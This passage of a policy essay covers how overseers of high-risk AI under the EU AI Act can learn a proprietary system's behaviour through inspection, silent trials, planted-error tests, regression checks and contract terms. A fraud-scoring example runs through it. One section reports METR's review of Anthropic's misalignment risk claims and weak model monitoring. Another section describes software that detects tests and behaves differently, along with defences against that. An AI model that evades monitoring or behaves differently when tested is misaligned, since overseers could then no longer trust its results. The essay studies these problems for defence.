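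Article 86 of the AI Act reduces this problem by giving people affected by certain high-risk systems a separate right to an explanation from the deployer. This explanation covers the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, but the office might be able to provide it without knowing why the score was 85.

### The inspector and the caseworker

Laux distinguishes two kinds of oversight by when a person can intervene. In first-degree oversight, a person can influence a decision before it is made, as a judge does when considering an algorithm's risk assessment of a defendant. In second-degree oversight, a person reviews the result afterwards and can only correct it, as an auditor or appeals board does. The caseworker exercises first-degree oversight if she sees a flag before it delays a payment, while the inspector exercises second-degree oversight.

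The two jobs require different knowledge. In Laux's hospital example, a doctor using AI has to know medicine and how to work with the system, while an auditor may need less medicine and more statistics to detect bias in the recommended treatments. In the benefits office, an inspector could calculate whether the software flags foreign nationals more often than it should. The caseworker might know that a local cannery pays most of its workers in autumn, which makes honest incomes look suspicious. An inspector without that knowledge could easily miss the problem.

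Their incentives differ too. A caseworker may be short of time, whereas an auditor may want the company to hire the same firm again. Notified bodies could have a similar incentive, because a provider that needs one may choose any in the EU. Laux suggests rotating auditors to keep them from becoming too close to the industry, but acknowledges that new auditors have less experience with the systems they examine.

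Public authorities do not depend on providers for business, but secrecy can make their decisions hard to judge. Söderlund retells Pasquale's example of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in 2012 was investigating whether Google had manipulated search results in favour of its own services. Soon after a recommendation to sue Google, the FTC closed the case with a short public statement. Pasquale suspected that political appointees had overruled the recommendation, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the investigators had found too little evidence or had lost an internal argument. The European Commission investigated similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

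A lack of money could hinder inspections. Market surveillance authorities do most of the work of enforcing the Act nationally, and Söderlund considers the underfunding of Europe's data protection authorities a worrying precedent. Authorities also need staff who understand the systems they inspect, but more than 60 percent of EU companies trying to recruit IT specialists struggle to fill the posts. Authorities may therefore take a long time to inspect a system such as a town's fraud-detection software.

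Even a well-funded inspector may be unable to explain a complex model. Some legal scholars therefore reject confidential inspection as a compromise for important public decisions. Söderlund quotes one of them, Madalina Busuioc, who argues that algorithms in such cases "can neither be secret (proprietary) nor uninterpretable". If lawmakers adopted that rule, the benefits office would have to buy different software. This would be the simplest solution if an open and interpretable model worked about as well, but otherwise the office would have to accept a worse model.

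### Inspection at a frontier AI company

Some developers of the most advanced AI models now invite outsiders to examine confidential material. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let the AI evaluation non-profit METR read the internal version of a report on its models' risks. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

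Confidential examples left out of the published report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that inspectors can learn something important that a company does not tell the public.

It is weaker evidence that inspectors can pass that knowledge on. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic reviewed the text. Readers therefore know that the monitoring has weaknesses, but they cannot use the withheld examples to judge how serious these are. The reviewers also worked only from the internal report, so they checked Anthropic's account of its safeguards but did not test the safeguards themselves.

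A later inspection went deeper, and Anthropic removed more from the published results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. But it acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment about which one is right. Laux's concern about repeat business makes such trust harder to justify when a company hires and pays its own auditor.

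### What reaches the caseworker

If an authority inspects the benefits software and finds that it discriminates, the authority can order the provider to correct the problem or can have the software taken off the market. This benefits both the caseworker and the claimants, and the caseworker doesn't need to understand the algorithm. Such inspection may well be the most effective form of oversight available for hidden faults that affect whole groups of people.

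If the authority finds nothing wrong, the caseworker learns at most that the software has passed. She still lacks the knowledge she needs for effective oversight, even if the authority has it. A clean report would not tell her which future flags are mistaken, and it could make her oversight worse if she takes it as a reason to check flags less carefully.

The inspector may have learned things that would help the overseer, but Article 78 restricts sharing some of them. Many useful warnings, though, would reveal hardly anything about the formula. An authority could tell overseers that the software often misjudges people with irregular earnings without disclosing how it weighs earnings. It could also require the provider to add a missing limitation to the instructions for use, since Article 13 requires these to be complete. But neither Article 74 nor Article 78 requires an authority to turn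 its findings into guidance for overseers.

Another option would be to let the overseer see the trade secret under a duty of confidentiality. EU law already allows this kind of access in some lawsuits. Under Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which the Court of Justice sets out in its judgment, a judge in a case about the misuse of a trade secret can restrict access to confidential documents to a small group, which must include at least one individual from each party, as well as the lawyers. If the provider sued the benefits office for reconstructing its formula, the office might choose the caseworker, who could then read the formula legally. It would make more sense to offer her a confidentiality agreement before anyone goes to court.

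Even with the formula in front of them, neither she nor the inspector would know how well the software works on her claims. Söderlund cites the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski's warning that a model which performs well on the data sets used in an assessment can still "fail egregiously" on other data. An authority that approved the software in March would have no reason to know about the cannery's autumn wages unless someone from the office told it.

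## The argument for a test phase and what testing can show without the algorithm

The benefits office could find out how the software treats cannery workers by running their claims through it. It would need neither the formula nor an inspector. The argument for a test phase builds on this in three steps:

- An overseer needs to know how the system behaves in the place where she works.
- She can observe this behaviour without seeing the algorithm.
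- A period of supervised use, before anyone relies on the outputs, can therefore teach her what she needs to know and leave the trade secret intact.

The claim about what an overseer needs is fairly well supported, because most of the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues expect of her concerns the system's behaviour and the effects of intervening. But a silent trial can't teach her all of it, because nobody acts on the scores. The caseworker has no flags to clear, so she can't see the effects of clearing one.

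In medicine this gap could be dangerous. Griesel and Matschak cite the legal scholar Ulrich Gassner, who notes that switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal. The test phase should therefore continue after the silent trial. In this stage, the overseer would see the outputs and practise her interventions while a colleague checks them.

### Who has called for testing

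The EU expert group's idea that testing can make up for weaker oversight comes from its 2019 ethics guidelines. The argument above instead uses testing to prepare the overseer for her job. According to the European Commission, a pilot of the guidelines ended in December 2019, and in July 2020 the group presented a checklist based on them that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves.

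Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence, including from experiments, that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. Green also wants the source code and training data to be open, and so would probably reject a test phase offered in place of disclosure.

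Walter (2023) made a similar demand of the AI Act in *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the Commission's proposal. Walter would let people monitor AI only where tests have shown that those people prevent harmful outcomes in the specific case, so evidence that overseers do well in another town would not be enough. Langer and colleagues also doubt that results transfer easily between settings.

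These authors mainly doubt that people are good at overseeing AI. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) addresses secrecy more directly. It starts from the fact that intellectual property rights prevent users from inspecting the software they depend on, and develops black-box methods to help overseers without that access. However, it proposes a monitoring tool rather than a trial period.

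### What 300 cases can show

Suppose the office receives 100 applications a month, so a three-month trial covers 300. The caseworker worries that the software may confuse two people with the same name and score one on the other's debts. She finds no such mix-up in the 300 applications.

If the true rate of mix-ups is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the office can rule out any rate that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. For 300 cases, the cutoff is where (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, or a rate of about 1 percent. The office can therefore be 95 percent confident that the software mixes up no more than about one applicant in a hundred. At 1,200 applications a year, a 1 percent rate could still affect twelve families.

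A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean cases. The table shows how quickly the numbers grow.

| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 applications a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | Under three weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Three months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Two and a half years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Twenty-five years |

No town will run a trial for 25 years, so a test phase of this kind can't show that a failure is very rare.

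The results are even weaker for small groups. If 15 of the 300 applications come from cannery workers and the software handles all 15 well, its failure rate for cannery workers could still be as high as 18 percent. If the trial runs from March to May, it may not include any recent autumn wages, and a clean result would then provide no evidence about the problem the caseworker has in mind.

She may also miss faults that nobody has thought of. A fault that occurs once in 200 cases has a 78 percent chance of appearing in 300 cases, since 1 − (199/200)³⁰⁰ is about 0.78. For a 95 percent chance, she would need about 600 cases. If the fault does appear in the 300, she will probably see it only once or twice and may dismiss it as an oddity.

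Testing works much better for common errors. With two frauds and twenty flags in every hundred applications, as before, the trial would include six frauds and 60 flags, 54 of them on honest households. That is 18 percent of the 294 honest applicants, and the true rate would probably lie between 14 and 23 percent. The caseworker would also learn that nine in ten flags are wrong, which may be the most useful thing she could know about the software.

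The office would learn little from the same trial about the frauds the software misses. Even if the software flagged all six, it could still miss up to 39 percent of frauds in the long run. The office could lower that limit to 5 percent if the software caught 59 frauds out of 59, but that many would take about two and a half years to come in.

A test can detect discrimination if it is severe. Suppose 60 of the 300 applicants are foreign nationals. If the software flags 21 of them and 39 of the other 240, the rates are 35 and 16 percent, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But if it flags 15 foreign nationals and 45 others, the rates are 25 and 19 percent. The true gap could then be anything from 18 points against foreign nationals to 6 points in their favour, so the office could not tell whether the software it bought was discriminatory.

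All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble future ones and are independent of each other. Three hundred applications from tenants of the same landlord provide less evidence than 300 unrelated ones.

### Choosing the cases

The office can choose which cases to test instead of relying on the applications it happens to receive. *Should you Rely on That AI?* is a report from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, on a 2021 workshop about testing AI for the US military. It accepts that nobody can test every case, and recommends collecting test data strategically, looking for anomalies and using simulation to explore unusual cases before deployment.

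The benefits office can do this most simply by using its archive. It could run 300 old applications from cannery workers, including many from the autumn, which would lower the bound for that group from 18 percent to 1 percent if the system handled them all correctly. It could also run 59 proven frauds in an afternoon. This is stratified sampling, in which the tester decides in advance how many cases to draw from each group. Because the sample no longer matches the town's population, the office has to reweight the results before calculating an overall error rate.

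Archives have their own bias, because the proven frauds are only the ones that the office caught. The software could flag all 59 and still miss a kind of fraud that nobody there has ever noticed. Good results would also be weak evidence if the provider had trained the software on the same files.

Testers also need to know the right answer for each case. In a silent trial, they compare the software's output with the caseworker's own decision, which may be wrong. Some questions, such as whether the software is fair, have no agreed standard. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. The office might want to flag the same share of applicants from every nationality, or it might want honest applicants of every nationality to face the same risk of being flagged. If fraud rates differ between the groups, the software may be unable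 to do both.

Before the trial begins, the office should choose its definition and decide which results would make it reject the software. Langer and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. An office that has spent three months and a lot of money on a trial will be tempted to do that.

### Testing the overseer

Counting the software's mistakes in a trial does not show whether the caseworker will catch them. Langer and colleagues suggest having overseers monitor a system for a set period and recording whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the decisions that need overriding. Serious errors may be too rare to provide a proper test, so the organisers can plant some. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, lists "forced error" among the applicable measures in its guide to human oversight.

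Suppose the organisers alter 20 scores and the caseworker catches all 20. By the same formula used for the software, she could still be missing up to 14 percent of such errors. If she catches only 15, or three-quarters, the organisers can use that rate to estimate how many genuine errors she has overlooked. For example, if she has also found nine genuine errors, there were probably about twelve, and she missed three.

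This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A score of 95 for a pensioner whose circumstances haven't changed in ten years is too easy to spot. The organisers also have to correct the altered scores before they affect anyone's payment. The caseworker may be unusually alert because she knows she is being tested, so the result is better evidence of her ability to spot errors than of how she will perform on a busy day a year later.

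Langer and colleagues think such tests require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, whom few town halls employ. One solution they offer is to start with a checklist and run an empirical test if the answers are not clear enough. That would save money, but the office would have to be honest about which answers are unclear.

### What access to the model would add

A tester with white-box access might need fewer test cases. In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, a paper for a US Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Freeman and Wach (2023) considered whether this could justify buying the rights to a system's model and data. They hypothesized that access to the model would reduce the number of test cases needed for a given level of assurance, that access to the training data and learning algorithm would reduce it further, and that access to the system's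 design documents would reduce it further still. A buyer could then compare the price of access with the cost of testing.

The hypothesis is plausible, but Freeman and Wach did not measure any reduction in the number of tests. They built a test bed in which an existing image-recognition program tracked soccer players in a video and vehicles filmed by drones. The decisive experiment would vary how much the testers know and measure how many tests they need, but Freeman and Wach left it for future work.

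The benefits software shows why knowing the model might help so much. Suppose it uses ten facts about each household, each with five possible values, so that there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, possible applications. If the caseworker knew that the software simply adds up points for each fact, she could work out every possible score from 41 applications: one to start from, and four variations for each of the ten facts. With only black-box access, she could guess that the software works this way and test the guess on more applications, but she could never be certain.

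Freeman and Wach give a theoretical reason for this. Systems with equivalent internal structures behave equivalently, but many different structures can produce the same pattern of inputs and outputs. Two fraud programs could give the same results on all 300 applications in the trial and different results on the next one.

The office can also reduce the testing it needs by combining its results with earlier ones. Freeman and Wach use a standard Bayesian method, in which a tester starts with an estimate, decides how many test cases it should count as, and adds the new results. Suppose the provider reports that the software reads payslips correctly 98 percent of the time, and the office counts this as 100 of its own cases. The office then starts with 98 successes and 2 failures. If its own trial adds 288 successes and 12 failures, the combined estimate is 386 out of 400, or 96.5 percent.

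The provider's figure deserves more weight the more closely its tests resembled the work in the office. Freeman and Wach did not know how the makers of the image-recognition program had tested it, so they could not tell how far the earlier results applied and had to do more testing. A provider could spare the office some of this work by disclosing its test methods, without revealing the algorithm, but some providers treat those methods as trade secrets too.

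### Software that behaves differently under test

A trial is misleading if the software behaves differently afterwards. Biewer and colleagues recount how diesel car manufacturers spent more than ten years selling millions of cars with software that turned off the emission cleaning outside the official test. Cheating was easy because the EU used a single test with a precisely defined speed profile, which the software could recognise. Biewer and colleagues call hidden functions that work against the user's interests "software doping".

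A silent trial is harder to cheat than a laboratory test, because the applications are real and arrive in the usual way. But the provider knows when the trial begins and ends. If the software runs on the provider's servers, the provider can also treat this customer differently. Even an honest provider could assign its best engineers to the town for three months and then move them to the next customer.

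As a remedy, Biewer and colleagues propose testing near the official conditions as well as under them. The user and the manufacturer agree on a set of standard inputs, on ways to measure how far apart two inputs or two outputs are, and on a limit for each distance. If an input is within the input limit of a standard input, its output must be within the output limit of the output for that standard input. A car driven on a slightly different speed profile must therefore produce nearly the same emissions as in the official test.

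A more flexible version lets the permitted difference in outputs depend on the difference in inputs. For a program *P* that always gives the same output for the same input, the rule is:

*d*ₒᵤₜ(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i*′)) ≤ *f*(*d*ᵢₙ(*i*, *i*′))

Here *i* is a standard input, *i*′ is any other input, the two *d* functions measure distance, and *f* sets the tolerance. The benefits office might decide that two applications that differ only in nationality have a distance of zero and must receive the same score. It might also allow a €50 difference in monthly income to change the score by up to three points.

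A computer can then search for pairs of applications that break the rule. Biewer and colleagues use a technique called probabilistic falsification, which guides the search towards inputs that are likely to produce a violation. Finding one pair that breaks the rule proves that the software has violated it, but if the search finds none, it may have missed some.

Biewer and colleagues also use this method in a monitor that runs while the system is in use, so it can detect problems that begin after a trial. They illustrate it with Unica, a fictional university employee who oversees a program that scores PhD applicants using their grades, test score and previous university. Checking every score for unfairness by hand would be tedious and error-prone, so the monitor alerts Unica to applicants the program may have treated unfairly.

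The same kind of monitor could help with the cannery by comparing a worker who earns most of her wages in autumn with an otherwise identical one who earns the same amount evenly over the year. But somebody must first decide that the two households are alike, and the caseworker can judge that better than the provider. The monitor would also miss a fault that affects all similar applicants equally, because it detects differences in treatment.

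### Updates and drift

A test phase provides evidence about the version that the office tested. If the provider later updates the software, the results may no longer apply. They can also become outdated without an update, for instance if a local cannery closes and many of its workers claim benefits.

ARLIS concludes that systems that keep learning need testing throughout their lives. It observes that the companies that build US military systems are typically responsible for a system's performance only until the military puts it into service. That makes sense for a submarine, which is eventually finished, but less sense for software that keeps changing. Langer and colleagues ask how often to retest oversight and whether an update or a change of staff should trigger a new test, but they do not settle either question.

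Retesting the software can take much less work than the original trial. The office could keep a fixed set of 3,000 old applications, run them through the software after every update and have a computer compare the new scores with the previous ones. If no score changed, the office could be 95 percent confident that the update affected no more than about one in a thousand similar applications. If 40 scores changed, the caseworker could read those 40 files and see what kinds of household the update had affected, without needing to know what the provider had altered.

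Running the set every month would also reveal unannounced updates by the provider. The office should replace some of the applications from time to time so the provider cannot adjust the software to suit them. The office would still have to watch the live flags for changes in the claimants, and its contract would have to allow continued access for testing.

A change of staff is harder to deal with, because a new caseworker has not taken part in the trial, and reading her predecessor's notes is a poor substitute for three months of comparing scores with decisions. The office could give her the old trial cases to decide without the scores, then let her compare her decisions with them. This would take her a few weeks and cost the provider nothing.

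### Copying a model by testing it

The more an office tests the software, the more it learns about the formula. In the example with ten facts and five values, the 41 applications that let the caseworker predict every score also give her a complete copy of the model. She might not even have to choose the applications, because a silent trial with 300 varied ones produces 300 equations with 41 unknowns, which a spreadsheet can solve if the software reports exact totals. A provider with such a simple formula could hardly keep it secret from any attentive customer, with or without a test phase.

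Complex models are harder to copy. If every pair of facts can also add its own points, the number of unknowns rises from 41 to 761, and 300 applications are no longer enough. Many machine-learning models are far more complicated than this. But a competitor could collect many scores and train its own model to imitate them, and the result might be good enough to sell even if it isn't an exact copy.

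A test phase therefore involves a trade-off between testing and secrecy. Simple software is easy to test thoroughly but also easy to copy. The algorithm of a complex model can stay secret, but the model may have faults that 300 test cases will not reveal.

Providers can make copying harder by rounding the scores or limiting the number of applications a customer may enter, but both measures also weaken the test. A limit of 500 applications a month would be enough for the silent trial but not for rerunning 3,000 old cases after an update. If the provider reported only whether the software had flagged a household, the caseworker could not tell a borderline case from an extreme one.

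It might be better to separate the caseworker's learning from the large statistical tests. She needs to see the full scores for the few hundred applications she uses to learn how the software behaves. For the 3,000 old cases, the office could accept a list of the files whose scores had changed, without the scores. Such a list would be far less useful to anyone trying to copy the model, but the office would have to trust the provider to compile it correctly or pay an independent tester to do it.

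## Rules and contracts for testing in the operating environment

How much testing the benefits office can insist on depends mainly on whether the software is already on the market. The AI Act regulates any trial on live cases in some detail before the software reaches the market, but afterwards the office has to rely on its contract with the provider.

### A test under Article 60

Article 60 of the AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real workplaces before selling them. The Act defines such a test as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*). The aim is to collect reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A test that follows the rules doesn't count as placing the system on the market.

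Suppose the provider is still developing the fraud software and wants to try it in the town. Under the amended Act, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, the test would go like this:

1. The provider writes a test plan. It covers the objectives and method, the place, the people involved, the duration, and how the provider will monitor and organise the test.
2. The provider sends the plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise silent approval.
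3. The provider registers the test in an EU database under a unique number, along with its contact details and other information listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9*. Tests for police, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.
4. The provider tells the benefits office everything about the test that matters to its decision to take part, and supplies the instructions for use. The two then sign an agreement on their roles and responsibilities.
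5. The applicants give informed consent.
6. The test runs for no longer than it needs to, and for six months at most. The provider can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people from both the provider and the office oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard whatever the software recommends.
7. The provider reports the final outcomes to the authority.

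The provider is liable for any damage the test causes. It must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the software turned out to discriminate unlawfully against foreign nationals, the provider would have to correct the problem immediately or suspend the test.

The rule on reversing outputs affects how the office should design its trial, because clearing a flag doesn't undo a delayed payment. A silent trial avoids this problem. In the later stage, when the caseworker sees the scores, the office could keep paying everyone on time while she practises on the flags.

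### Consent and the time limit

Consent will probably be the hardest condition to meet. The provider has to explain the test clearly, including how long it will last and how applicants can ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. Applicants can refuse to take part, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and neither choice may count against them. They can also have their data deleted.

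A family that needs help with the rent may not believe that last assurance, since refusing to join a test of fraud software could look suspicious. If 40 percent of applicants agree, the office will need seven and a half months to collect 300 cases. Those cases may well include fewer than the six frauds it would otherwise expect, because people who are committing fraud have the best reason to refuse.

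An exception for law enforcement lets the provider run a test without consent if asking for consent would make the test impossible, the test has no negative effect on the people involved, and the provider deletes their data afterwards. A benefits office could use this exception only if national law gives it the job of preventing or investigating crimes, and most caseworkers handle ordinary claims.

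These two conditions would suit a silent trial well, since it affects no decisions and the provider has no need to keep the applicants' data. The EU could have let any public body run silent trials on these terms, but it didn't. A provider might argue that applicants whose scores nobody uses are not taking part in the test, but that would be risky because the software still processes their applications.

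The time limit is less of a problem. If everyone consented, a full year would provide 1,200 cases, enough to rule out a failure rate above about one in 400 if the system handled them all without a failure. But a six-month test starting in January would miss the cannery's autumn wages, so before agreeing to take part, the office should ask for the plan to cover the autumn.

Old cases are easier to use because the Act covers testing before a system goes on the market only if it takes place in real-world conditions. If the provider ran the office's archived claims through the software in its own laboratory, it would need to comply with data protection law but not with Article 60.

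### When the authority can intervene

The market surveillance authority can demand information about a test, inspect it without warning and check how the provider is conducting it. Under Article 76, if the authority learns of a serious incident or has other grounds to think the provider is breaking the rules, it can suspend the test, end it, or make the provider and the office change any part of it. It must give reasons for its decision and explain how the provider can challenge it.

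The information may come from the provider or from "any third party", so the caseworker could report that nobody had asked the applicants for consent, or that the office was delaying payments because of test scores. Article 76 doesn't require her to prove it or to understand the software. But the authority may choose not to act, and since a plan can be approved by default after 30 days, it may know very little about the test when she contacts it.

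### Regulatory sandboxes

Article 57 provides another route, the regulatory sandbox, in which an authority helps a provider develop and test a system for a limited time under a plan the two have agreed. The authority gives guidance on risks and on how to comply with the Act. If the provider keeps to the plan and follows the guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act, though the provider remains liable to anyone it harms. The benefits office can't apply for a place by itself, but it can join the provider's application.

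A sandbox has two advantages for testing fraud software. The authority can waive the time limit for a live test, so the office could collect more than a year of cases. It can also waive the specific rule protecting people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. That waiver is harder to justify in a test on housing claimants, although the authority must still agree other safeguards with the participants.

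The other advantage is that Article 59 allows participants in a sandbox to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of several areas, including the efficiency and quality of public services. Testers must need real personal data to check one of the Act's requirements, because anonymised or artificial data would not be enough, and the test must not lead to any decision about the people concerned. The office could probably run its archive through the software on these terms without asking each former applicant.

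Article 59 also forbids sharing personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it. A fraud score attached to a named household is personal data, so the caseworker probably couldn't keep the scored files to train her successor. She could keep general notes, for instance that the software performs poorly when earnings are irregular.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons learned. Other authorities must take the report into account in the provider's favour when they check whether the system complies. The public can read it only if both the provider and the authority agree. A town that later buys the software therefore has no right to see the report, even though it may be the best independent evidence of how the software performs.

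The European Commission has to adopt common rules for how sandboxes work, and it invited comments on a draft until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*. In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) noted that the Commission had not yet adopted any. It also warned that some national authorities might get more resources than others, and that providers might choose the less strict sandboxes.

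EU governments have agreed on a recommendation about regulatory sandboxes in general. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's September proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, although the proposal looks modest and is non-binding. The final version suggests that countries set conditions on liability, intellectual property, confidential information and how a product moves to the market after testing (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, The Brussels Times, 2026). These would be good subjects for a test agreement too, but the published summary doesn't mention the people who will have to oversee the product.

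### The July 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the testing rules and the timetable. Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding on benefits. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices, though the separate laws on testing those products still apply.

The new Article 60a covers AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The amendments also moved machinery into this group. Each country may decide whether to allow real-world tests of these systems. If it does, it must adopt a framework that requires the provider and the authority to agree on a plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Article 60's conditions on consent, duration and qualified overseers also apply.

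The condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the outputs does not apply to these tests. The amending regulation gives no reason, but the likely one is that nobody can undo a car's turn into traffic. An overseer has to stop the system before it does harm, so she needs to recognise the warning signs. Her preparation therefore matters more than in the benefits office, where an overseer can think about a flag overnight.

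The main dates are now as follows:

| What applies | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Annex III systems under Article 60 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| At least one AI sandbox running in every member state, alone or jointly | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including the benefits software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
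| Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms that Article 60 took effect on schedule. The duties for high-risk systems were postponed, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

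The last row of the table could matter most to the benefits office. If a provider puts a system on the market before the duties begin, the duties apply to that system only once its design changes significantly, or from August 2030 if it is meant for public authorities. According to the amending regulation, this grace period covers every copy of the same type and model. If the provider sells the fraud software to one town in 2027 and doesn't change the design, another town could buy it in 2029 and have no right under the Act to proper instructions for use until August 2030.

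A town that joins an Article 60 test is better off in this respect because the provider must give it the instructions for use as a condition of the test, and that condition already applies.

### Whether the testing rules help the overseer

The purpose of these rules, according to the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, is to speed up the development and marketing of high-risk systems, with safeguards for the people affected. The EU did not write them with overseers in mind, so the caseworker benefits only indirectly.

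She does benefit from the rule that qualified people must oversee the test on the office's side as well as the provider's. If the office chooses her, she will spend months with the software before it affects any claimant. The test is also supposed to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively. A provider that took this requirement seriously would plant errors and see whether she caught them.

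But Article 60 doesn't require the office to choose the person who will later oversee the system, so it could send someone from the IT department. Whoever it sends must already have the necessary training when the test begins, whereas the argument for a test phase is that overseers acquire much of their knowledge during it. The provider reports the outcomes to the authority and has no duty to tell the office. The provider will also probably change the software because of what it learned, so the caseworker may understand well only a version that never goes on sale.

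These gaps are easy to close because the provider and the office have to sign an agreement anyway. They could name the caseworker in it, promise her the results and give her a shorter second trial of the finished version. The Act leaves these terms to negotiation.

### Buying a finished product

Most towns will first encounter the software when it is already for sale. Article 60 no longer applies by then, because it covers tests before a system is placed on the market or put into service. The rest of the Act gives the buyer no right to a test phase either. Article 13 entitles the buyer to instructions, and Article 26 requires it to assign a competent overseer and monitor the system. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effect of most Annex III systems on fundamental rights before first using them.

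These duties bind the office, not the provider. The office could reasonably argue that it needs a trial to carry them out well, but if the provider replies that the licence allows only normal use, the office can't rely on the Act to insist on one.

On the other hand, nothing in the Act stops a buyer from running its own silent trial. As a deployer using the software cautiously, the office wouldn't need the authority's approval or consent under the Act's testing rules, and it could continue for as long as it liked, although data protection law would still apply. It is a little strange that a provider must meet a long list of conditions to test an unfinished system, while a town that has bought the same system can put every application through it from the first day.

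The July amendments do make it easier to test for bias. In exceptional cases, deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for bias, if other data would not be enough. The office could use this to check whether the software flags some ethnic groups more often than others. It would have to do the analysis itself, because it may not pass the data to anyone else, including the provider. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

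### Rules made for missing access

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for the federal government, gave US agencies more specific instructions in a memo known as M-24-10. Agencies had to test any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, under conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. An agency without access to the source code, models or data had to test another way, such as by "querying the AI service and observing the outputs" or by giving its test data to the vendor and getting the results back. The memo encouraged pilots and limited releases for the final stage of testing.

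The Trump administration replaced this memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept the rule on alternative test methods for "high-impact AI". The rule is close to the idea of a test phase, since an agency with only black-box access must still test the system by other means. It gives agencies no right against a vendor, but it puts them in a good bargaining position, because an agency that has to test a system can't easily buy one from a company that forbids testing. Letting the vendor run the test is the weaker option, because the agency has to trust the vendor's report and its staff learn little about how the system behaves.

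Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires that the government "retains the right to access and test" automated decision systems, including their proprietary components. The government can also authorise outsiders to review them. This goes further than the American rule because the vendor has to agree to this access in the licence. But the right exists for audits, investigations, enforcement and court cases, with safeguards against disclosure. An overseer who only wants to learn how the system behaves would have to rely on a separate duty to train staff to review and explain its decisions.

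Banks have the longest experience with secret models, because they buy many of them. In guidance issued in 2011 and since superseded (SR 11-7), US regulators expected banks to validate their own use of a vendor's model even if they couldn't see the code. Banks might then have to rely more on "sensitivity analysis and benchmarking". In sensitivity analysis, a tester changes one input at a time and watches the output, much as the caseworker does when she changes only the date of a move. In benchmarking, the tester compares the model with another one. The regulators also expected banks to get evidence from vendors of how the vendors had designed and tested the product.

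That last expectation is the most useful one for the benefits office, because it means customers should routinely ask vendors for their test results. It worked in banking partly because vendors knew that a bank that couldn't justify its use of a model had to answer to its regulator. Banks also employ statisticians to do the work, while a town with two people in its IT department would need help.

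Public buyers in Europe can use model contract clauses for AI that a group of procurement specialists developed with the Commission's support. In the version for high-risk systems, the supplier commits to the buyer to meet many of the Act's requirements. The supplier must also help explain individual results, including the main factors behind a result and what would have changed it. This would give the caseworker much of the local explanation that she has no clear right to under the Act. A town could also use the clauses before the Act's duties begin.

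But the clauses are voluntary and aren't a complete contract. They leave out matters such as liability, intellectual property and acceptance, the stage at which a buyer decides whether a product is good enough to pay for. They would not cover most of a test phase, so the office has to write those terms itself.

### Terms for the benefits office

A workable test agreement for the fraud software would need at least the following terms:

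- The caseworker who will oversee the software takes part from the beginning, with fewer claims to handle while she does. She can stop the trial without asking the provider.
- The trial starts silently. The provider and the office agree in advance what has to happen before she sees live scores, and no flag delays a payment until the trial is over.
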